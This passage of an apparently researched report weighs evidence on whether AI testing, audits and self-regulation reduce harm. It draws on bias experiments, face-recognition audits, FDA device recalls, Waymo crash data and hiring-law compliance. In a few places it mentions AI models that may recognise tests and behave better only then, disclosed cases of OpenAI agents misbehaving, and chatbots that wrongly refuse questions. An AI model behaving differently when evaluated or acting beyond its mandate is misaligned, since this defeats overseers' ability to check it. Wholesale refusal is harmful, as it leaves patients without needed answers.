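| Unrepresentative data only | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative data | Less bias; the data accounted for most of the bias in the experiment |
| Unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because the errors varied less, not because bias fell |
| Unrepresentative data, the reminder and a short paper on correcting such data | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice; most didn't follow it and produced worse programs than those who got only the reminder |

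Representative data worked best partly because the engineers' programs no longer learned from a distorted sample. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers themselves, who worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives when they had better data. An extra hour of work improved a program more when the data was good, so the engineers had more reason to keep working.

The researchers also varied the incentives within each condition. Students faced a higher or lower accuracy threshold for passing the assignment and could earn more or less extra credit for beating it. These incentives had the most effect on students with representative data, so a company that offers a bonus for fairness should expect less from it if its team has poor data.

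The reminder result shows why accuracy is a poor measure of bias. Suppose a program underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its mean squared error for women, a common measure of inaccuracy, is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder leads the engineer to work more carefully and the standard deviation falls to 15, the mean squared error falls to 10² + 15² = 325. The program is 35% better by this measure but still underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average.

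The paper on technical methods explained how to correct for a distorted sample. For example, if the data contains only 20 of every 100 women who are good at mathematics, a program can give each of them five times as much weight. The engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but they may have been better programmers to begin with, since the researchers could randomize only who received the paper. A company that publishes such guidance on its internal website should probably expect most engineers not to follow it. Building the correction into the software they already use would be better.

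The study found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. However, two men's programs were more likely to make similar errors than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair improved performance. Suppose each program's errors have a variance of 100. Averaging two programs' predictions reduces the variance to 90 if the correlation between their errors is 0.8, but to 60 if it is 0.2. A diverse team can therefore help, though the gain in this experiment came from combining separate predictions.

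*Biased Programmers?* is a four-page summary that gives a size for only one effect, the one-third share. It also describes the 60 freelancers as 20% of the participants, although 60 out of 400 would be 15%. Neither point changes the order of the results, but a manager couldn't use the summary to calculate how much bias a given budget would remove.

The larger problem is applying the results to current products. The engineers trained a small program from scratch on a table of data, and every prediction had a correct answer. A team that builds a health chatbot on another company's language model usually can't replace the training data, so it can't use the most effective measure in the experiment. Better data also wouldn't fix a badly chosen target, such as medical costs used to represent illness. The experiment supports spending money on data where a team controls it, but provides little evidence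 about how well red teaming or output filters work.

### What happens after outsiders publish a fault

Products already on sale provide another kind of evidence, because outsiders can test them, publish the results and test them again. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Buolamwini and Gebru, which tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

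The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. PowerToFly's *How to reduce bias in AI* attributes the gap to the data and, ultimately, to who built the programs. The Cowgill experiment supports the emphasis on data, but not the idea that an engineer from an under-represented group will write a less biased program from the same data.

The researchers told the companies about their results before publication. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports a second test from August 2018, which used the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

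| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for darker-skinned women didn't reduce overall accuracy. This is evidence that the products themselves improved, not just the testing. Amazon and Kairos could have read the published study and looked for the same fault in their own products, but they still had high error rates six months later. Companies may be much more easily persuaded to fix a fault when an audit names them than when it names only other companies.

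The comparison has weaknesses. The first round did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they might also have improved, from a worse starting point. The three audited companies may already have been working on new versions. Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of publicity from other differences between them. Still, a drop in the error rate from 34.5% to 4.1% in little more than a year is hard to explain by ordinary progress alone, especially when two competitors remained above 20%.

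All three companies had engineers who could run 1,270 photographs through a program and compare the results by group, so the audit doesn't prove that outsiders are better at testing than a company's own staff. An outsider can't tell whether the companies hadn't run such a test or had run it and released their products anyway. The auditors chose groups whose results a single average would hide, and published the findings where customers could see them. A company can test the same groups internally, but it rarely has a reason to publish a bad result.

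A second test on the same photographs can also mislead, because a company can tune its product to them. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some photographs secret until the retest. If a product improves greatly on the published photographs but only slightly on the secret ones, the company has mostly tuned it to the test.

A retest is even harder to interpret for current AI models than for programs that guess gender from photographs because, unlike those programs, a current model may recognise the test and behave better only for that reason. This remains a possible explanation for the better behaviour of newer Claude models after the July 2026 incident.

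### Why there are so few controlled studies

Controlled experiments on company practice are rare. Only two of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues used them. Another three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and most relied on interviews. Researchers can learn from interviews why an engineer skipped a fairness test, but not whether running it would have improved the product.

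The count leaves out some relevant work, such as the experiment on the ACM's code, which concerned software in general. But adding a few more experiments wouldn't change the conclusion much. Cowgill complained of a "lack of empirical data about AI process and outcomes" at an MIT seminar covered by Paula Klein.

Experiments are difficult partly because a control group would have to go without the procedure, and no responsible company would release an untested medical product just to run one. But companies already triage, giving a lighter review to features that seem less risky. A company could randomly choose some of those features for a full assessment, with bias tests and red teaming, and give the rest the usual light review. No product would get less testing than it would have had without the trial.

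The company should assign whole teams, rather than individual features, to each type of review, because engineers who learn a method on one feature may use it on the next. Just before release, independent testers should examine every feature without knowing which review it had received. They should use tests the teams have never seen and count wrongful refusals, since a chatbot can avoid giving dangerous advice by refusing to answer anything. The researchers should publish their main measure in advance and record, for each feature, which faults the review found, which the team fixed, and which remained.

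Suppose 20% of features on the light route have a serious fault at release, and a full review would cut this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 200 features in each group. If features from the same team tend to have similar faults, it would need more. With four features per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the total would rise from about 400 to 640 features. That is roughly a quarter of the reviews Microsoft does in a year, so a large company could run the trial alone and several smaller ones could run it together.

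A third group could receive only a short list of questions about who the feature might hurt. If this group did nearly as well as the group with full reviews, companies could get most of the benefit at a much lower cost. If it found many problems but fixed few, companies would know to spend more on engineers and less on questionnaires.

Even this trial would probably be too small to show whether fewer people came to harm. If 1% of features caused a serious incident and a full review halved that rate, the researchers would need about 4,700 features in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

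## Do tested products cause less harm? Evidence after release

Products already in use provide far more evidence about harm than a company could get from a trial of its own features, but a low rate of harm doesn't show that testing caused it. To show that, researchers would have to measure harm relative to use, because 20 injuries among ten million users is a better record than five among one million. They would also have to compare products that were tested to different degrees but whose makers were equally careful. A company that tests thoroughly probably also hires good engineers and answers complaints quickly, so its products might do less harm even if its tests never found a fault.

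AI medical devices provide the closest thing to a comparison between tested and untested products, and driverless cars have the best figures for harm per use. Most of the data needed to tell whether testing reduces harm from chatbots and agents are missing.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is similar enough to one already on sale. Because this route doesn't require prospective tests on people, some manufacturers run clinical tests and others don't. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups.

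In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared, AI-enabled devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. These accounted for 182 recall events, partly because a recall covering several devices counted once for each. The researchers counted a device as clinically validated if its public FDA summary reported a test on existing patient data or a prospective trial, which collects new data.

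About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This comparison is slightly biased against AI devices because many of them are new and have only had time for an early recall. But the study's survival estimates, which allow for this, also show recalls concentrated in the first year. Manufacturers recalled 3.4% of devices within one year and 8.2% within five, so the first year accounted for about two-fifths of the devices recalled in that period, compared with one-fifth if recalls were spread evenly.

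Diagnostic or measurement errors, the faults a clinical test is most likely to catch, caused 109 of the recall events, covering about 935,000 units. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, for example, that would mean recalling about 10% of the rest. Lee and colleagues adjusted the odds for medical specialty, company type and whether clearance came before 2020.

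Tinglong Dai, one of the study's authors, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The study cannot establish that causal claim, because the researchers recorded which devices had been validated and which had been recalled, but did not assign devices to be tested or not.

### A second study with a smaller effect

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to study nearly the same set of devices. It followed 903 devices until a recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days.

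| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The last column comes from a statistical model and describes one typical device, a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems. In the raw figures, manufacturers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one, but most of that gap disappears in the model.

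The model's main results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. Devices with missing information about a clinical study had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84, which would mean fewer recalls, to 3.52, which would mean many more. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they had decided to accept any association with at least an 80% probability that the hazard ratio was above 1. That threshold is much lower than usual and allows up to a one-in-five chance that the association is in the opposite direction.

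Hardware is one likely reason for the smaller effect. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device but only 2.1% of standalone software, and the combined products had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) in the model. A scanner with an AI feature can have mechanical or electrical faults that no test of the AI would find. Suppose half of the devices without a reported study were combined products, compared with 8% of those with one. Even if the studies had no effect, the recall rates would then be about 7.1% and 2.9%, almost as far apart as the real ones. These shares are invented, but they fit the total number of combined products, so hardware alone, which Lee and colleagues did not adjust for, could explain most of the raw gap.

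However, the model may adjust for too much, because it also accounts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If a clinical study prevents recalls by preventing those problems, comparing only devices with similar problem records hides part of the benefit. The model also shrinks uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices. The real association could therefore be stronger than 1.39.

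The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both started from the FDA's list. The number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential variable in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a 2026 tool that predicts recalls. This isn't independent confirmation either, because the tool's developers built it on the data that Lee and colleagues had compiled.

In the second study, the most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices concerned how people used the product, including failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected. Such problems appeared in the records of 12 of the 43 devices. Testing might therefore do the most good if it covers how people use the product. Tests run only on stored scans would miss errors such as a hurried radiographer choosing the wrong setting.

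### What recalls miss

Recalls are a rough proxy for harm. A device that misses tumours more often in one group of patients may never be recalled, because each missed tumour looks like bad luck to the doctor who later finds it. A manufacturer may also recall a device before it has hurt anyone. Recall counts leave out software updates that manufacturers don't label as recalls, so a company that fixes its errors quietly looks safer than one that announces them.

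Recalls also depend on how much people use a device. Suppose two devices each make a noticeable error once in 100,000 scans. If hospitals use the first for 10,000 scans, there is about a 10% chance that anyone will see the error. If they use the second for a million scans, somebody almost certainly will. The second device will look worse in a recall database even though the two are equally safe.

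The strongest result in the study by Lee and colleagues concerns publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. But large companies may have more devices in use and more staff to investigate complaints, which could explain much of the result.

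The link between testing and recalls could overstate or understate the benefit of testing, because companies that test may also be more careful in other ways. If manufacturers that run clinical studies also design better devices, the effect of better design will be attributed to testing. But if they also watch their products more closely after release, they will find and announce more faults, which will make testing look less effective than it is.

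A "tested" device may also have had very little testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), the source of the data on the 903 devices, found a reported clinical study for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Of those 13, only four had any details of the study's design reported, and only one had separate results for men and women. Evidence about effects on patients' health is rarer still. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere searched for trials and publications on 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

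A hospital choosing between two devices can still treat a missing clinical study as a warning sign, whether studies make devices safer or careful manufacturers are just more likely to run them. A manufacturer deciding whether to pay for a study needs to know which explanation is right. Better evidence for that decision would come from comparing successive devices from the same company, some with a clinical study and some without, and counting diagnostic errors per 100,000 scans instead of recalls.

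### Driverless cars and harm per mile

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash and mileage data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance.

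Waymo estimated the human rate from police records, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raised the estimate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be smaller but still 74%.

Two other objections also have limited force. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, a figure not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, injury claims were 92% below those of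 human drivers in general and 90% below those of people driving recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It included only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

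| | Miles | Crashes compared with human drivers | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Not part of the main comparison | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer | 81% fewer |

The close agreement on injuries is reassuring, although Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. Results vary much more between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Part of the variation in Waymo's figures comes from differences in the human drivers' injury rates. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, but its estimates for human drivers there are 6.71 and 1.95.

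### A low crash rate and a freeway ban

Waymo's regulatory record for 2026 looks much worse. *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis That Might Drive Onto Closed Freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company recalled over 3,800 cars in June because a software fault could lead them into closed construction zones on freeways at speed. The repair evidently wasn't enough. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) attributes the decision to incidents in which three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the cars had no collisions at the construction site and nobody was hurt there.

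Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. It was the second time in 2026 that it had stopped them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Two more recalls followed within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

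The crash figures cover only surface streets, so these events don't contradict them. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It also has too few miles overall for statistical conclusions about deaths. A car that drives into a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people at once, and the average injury rate would not reveal that risk beforehand.

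Recalls can be a poor measure of harm. Waymo recalled its whole fleet twice in one month, yet on city streets its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The studies of medical devices had no such injury rate to check their recall counts against.

### Why Waymo's record doesn't isolate testing

Waymo runs trials on closed courses, then expands in phases on public roads. It checks each new version of its software against acceptance criteria before release, and it presents its crash data partly as a check on whether those criteria work. Such testing very probably contributes to the low crash rate, since it would be unsafe to learn by trial and error on public streets whether a car stops for pedestrians.

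But the comparison is between Waymo's cars and human drivers, not between cars with more and less testing. Waymo's cars also have sensors facing in every direction, have no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, and can get help from remote employees. They operate in cities with hardly any snow. To isolate the effect of testing, researchers would need the crash rate of the same cars after a shorter test programme.

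Other companies could provide a rough comparison with Waymo if they published their mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but it couldn't calculate a rate for either company because only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver. Zoox's 10 crashes could be a worse record than Waymo's or a much better one, depending on whether its cars had driven five million miles or fifty million.

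Waymo could also compare its own software versions to see whether those that did better in tests later had fewer crashes. Its published results pool the versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version causes 50% more injury crashes than another, Waymo would need to drive each of them nearly 120 million miles. Minor collisions and near misses are more common, so comparing those would take less driving, but Waymo would first have to show that versions with fewer near misses also injure fewer people.

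### Chatbots and agents: incidents without a rate

Like Cruise and Zoox, most makers of chatbots and agents have known incidents but no public measure of use to divide them by. The right measure is also less obvious. Suppose the health chatbot gives 50 dangerous answers about doses in 100 million conversations, or one in two million. If only 500,000 of those conversations were about doses, the rate among the people at risk is one in 10,000.

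The most commonly cited figures are simple counts of incidents. According to Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report*, documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Wray (2026), the founder of a firm that advises on AI governance, cites this increase in an opinion article, *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

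The increase of about 55% in documented incidents from 2024 to 2025 doesn't show whether testing reduces harm. If people used AI products twice as much in 2025, the number of documented incidents per use fell by 22%. The count also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. If observers documented 1% of all incidents in 2024 and 1.55% in 2025, because journalists had become more interested in AI, the real number didn't change. The total also combines products that were carefully tested with products that weren't tested. Careful companies could have halved their incidents while new, careless companies caused enough additional incidents to raise the total.

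For the same reasons, a fall in the count wouldn't prove that the procedures work. Editors may stop covering chatbots that give bad advice once the story is no longer new. Reading the individual incidents is more useful than counting them, because a team can learn what has already gone wrong with products like its own.

OpenAI's disclosures about its agents have similar limits. By October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to an October article in Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The rate of misbehavior depends on how many tasks the agents carried out. It would be about one in 53,000 if they carried out a million tasks, and about one in 53 million if they carried out a billion. Both rates would be minimums, because they count only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to disclose.

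The number of cases a company publishes is a poor basis for ranking it against others. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes 19 cases may have safer agents than one that doesn't look and publishes none. If customers treated the higher number as the worse record, companies would have a reason to stop publishing. Customers could instead ask how many tasks the company searched, how it searched them, and what share of known failures the search would have caught.

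### Measuring harmful answers in real use

A company can get much better evidence from its own records by checking a random sample of conversations before and after a change. But when dangerous answers are rare, a difference between the samples may be due to chance. Suppose the health company finds 10 dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations with the old chatbot and 4 in 100,000 with a new version. It could truthfully announce a 60% fall, yet if the two versions were equally dangerous, a difference at least that large would still appear about 18% of the time. If it instead found 50 and 20 dangerous answers in samples of 500,000 conversations each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

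The users may also have changed between the two samples. If the company takes its first sample during a flu epidemic, that sample will include more questions about fever and doses than the second. A company that acts only after an unusually bad month will probably see an improvement whatever it does, because the next month is likely to be closer to average. Running both versions at once for randomly chosen users avoids these problems, but it would be wrong to keep giving patients a version the company knows is dangerous.

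A safer method is to replay real questions, with users' permission, and show the new answers only to reviewers. The company would keep two versions of the chatbot: the one from just before its safety tests and the one it released after fixing the faults those tests found. It would then give both versions the same questions, for example 200,000 about medicines. If the earlier version gave 60 dangerous answers and the released version gave 15, the fixes prevented about 45. Unlike the studies of medical devices and cars, this comparison involves the same company, users and questions, so the difference can't be due to some manufacturers being more careful than others.

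The method works best for single answers. It is harder to use for long conversations, because a different first answer would have led the user to ask something else, and for agents, because they need a simulated pharmacy or calendar to act on. The company also has to count wrongful refusals, because a version that refuses every question about doses would give no dangerous answers but would leave patients to guess the dose.

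Not every dangerous answer leads to an injury, because some users will ignore the advice or check it with a pharmacist. To estimate how many people came to harm, the company could contact everyone who received one of the 15 dangerous answers, which it should do anyway to warn them, and ask what they did next. If 3 of the 15 had taken the wrong dose, applying that proportion to the dangerous answers the fixes prevented would suggest about 9 fewer wrong doses per 200,000 questions. With only 15 people, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, so the fixes could have prevented between 2 and 22 wrong doses.

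## Do company procedures replace regulation or need it?

A company that keeps an earlier version of its chatbot can measure how many dangerous answers its safety fixes prevented, but the procedure doesn't require it to do so or to publish the result. Some people who work on AI policy oppose legislation on this because they think companies' own procedures protect the public sooner and better than laws would. Critics reply that the procedures exist largely to prevent legislation. Others want the law to require the procedures and want outsiders to check them.

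### Procedures instead of law

The argument for leaving testing to companies is that they know their products better than a regulator does and can act faster. The team behind the health chatbot knows which questions confuse it and can write 300 new test cases within days of an incident. A regulator would have to learn of the fault, draft a rule, consult on it and answer the comments, and by then the company might have replaced the model. A legal minimum can also reduce testing, because a company that used to run 5,000 test questions may stop at 1,000 if that is all the law requires.

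The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) applies the argument about speed to frontier AI (the most capable models), describing it as moving "on a different clock than conventional federal rulemaking".

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a summit in India in February that the AI industry can act responsibly on matters like child safety and jobs without legislation, because it knows what is right (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). Meta's refusal to add the parental controls that its own staff wanted suggests that a company can know what is right and still not do it.

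An industry could more plausibly police itself as a group. One company's scandal damages the others' reputations, so careful companies have a reason to pressure careless ones. Their engineers can also judge a rival's tests better than most officials could.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using principles, boards and reviews to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. In his 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner argued that companies often use talk of ethics as an alternative to regulation. He proposed ways to tell serious ethics work from ethics washing, such as checking whether independent outsiders oversee the work and whether the company explains how its commitments relate to the law.

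In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry of encouraging ethical debates to buy time and distract from effective regulation. He was one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, and he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses that Europe should never allow. He wrote that the group dropped the phrase under pressure and published a milder text about critical concerns.

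The charge can hold even if no one is dishonest. A company can publish its principles in good faith, legislators can conclude that the problem is under control, and the company can cut its testing budget two years later, when no one is checking.

The EU still passed a law after the European guidelines. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some forms of social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. The guidelines may have delayed or softened the legislation, but we can't know what would have happened without them. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing all ethical work in companies because some of it is a cover.

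One way to check for ethics washing is to see how a company reacts to a bill that would require what it already promises. In 2024 OpenAI, which had promised to test its models, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. That may have been an excuse, but companies can reasonably object to following a different law in each state. OpenAI's later conduct fits its stated reason. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that in September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. However, a company risks little by supporting a bill until the bill looks likely to pass.

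### Procedures that the law requires and checks

Many supporters of regulation want companies, rather than officials, to design the tests and the state to find out whether they work. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes this as the idea behind SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then verify their claims.

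The approach is meant for cases where the state knows too little to write good rules but could do harm by waiting. Disclosures and incident reports give the state evidence for better rules later. But a state without enough staff can end up trusting companies without verifying anything.

Outside testing has a similar weakness. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot faults but can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She said that changing it also requires things such as measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find.

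Deng and colleagues, who reviewed industry practice, similarly want regulators to favour substantive accountability over procedural compliance. They also argue that expecting a law can lead companies to build expertise before it takes effect. But the regulated firms in their review often adopted fairness testing without the expertise to do it.

### The chemical industry's experiment

The best-known evidence on whether an industry can regulate itself comes from American chemical companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

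The codes covered companies' practices rather than what their plants released. For example, a company had to work continually on reducing waste but could choose how much to reduce and where, so cutting office paper use could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never expelled one.

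*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of those companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

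King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more dangerous than others. Because plants also differ in size, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Companies with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. This fits the suspicion that some joined for protection, since a shared code makes careful and careless companies look alike from outside. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly.

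The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That analysis used little data, because it depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

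The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its value, though its main effect would have been on companies that never signed the code of conduct.

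The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The study covers only the old codes, which resemble an AI company's published principles more than the newer system does.

American nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. Plant operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox cite work by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute had few members, they competed little, and the government's nuclear regulator backed it. The institute twice sent the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose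 penalties.

Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, only because a law already forced plants to report their emissions. AI companies have no equivalent duty to report how many wrong doses or unfair rejections their products cause. If an AI code of conduct failed as Responsible Care did, outsiders might never be able to show it.

### Promises made near an inspector

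A regulator can also encourage companies to look for and report their own violations, usually in return for lower penalties. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had publicly committed to police themselves this way, and the researchers examined which of those plants then complied better with the law.

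Plants were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. A plausible reason is that a manager who signs to escape a penalty gets what they wanted as soon as they sign, while inspections keep reminding the plant that someone may check.

Plants with poor records followed through less often. Short and Toffel therefore regard self-regulation as useful for organisations that already want to comply, but not as a replacement for enforcement. Relying on procedures alone is a serious problem because the public most needs protection from the companies with the poorest records.

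The study is observational, so plants that were inspected more may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Air pollution is also easier to inspect than a language model, which can behave differently when it detects a test. The two studies' findings still agree, and both studies are based on plants' conduct rather than managers' opinions.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models inside and outside the company before release, protect the models from theft and publish the models' limitations. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them.

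Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They wrote a detailed marking scheme for the commitments and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

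A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because the researchers could mark only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A high score may reflect a good publications team rather than strong security. The study shows that voluntary promises produced very uneven disclosure, even among companies that had made them publicly to a president.

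### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates between sexes and between racial and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

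The law sets no minimum selection-rate ratio, so the hypothetical hiring screener, with a ratio of 0.70, would comply as long as its owner published that figure. The idea is that applicants, journalists and lawyers will see a bad ratio and act on it, but this only works if employers publish their ratios.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

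Only 18 of the 391 employers, fewer than one in 20, published reports, but the researchers couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law. An employer would publish nothing if it had no automated tool, or if it decided that its tool didn't "substantially assist" its managers, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. If 10% of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, nearly half of those complied. If 80% did, fewer than 6% complied. Because a missing report could mean either that an employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply to it, the researchers called the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance.

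An inspector with access to employers' records could tell these cases apart. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144 – Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement ineffective. The city department in charge relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools were misdirected.

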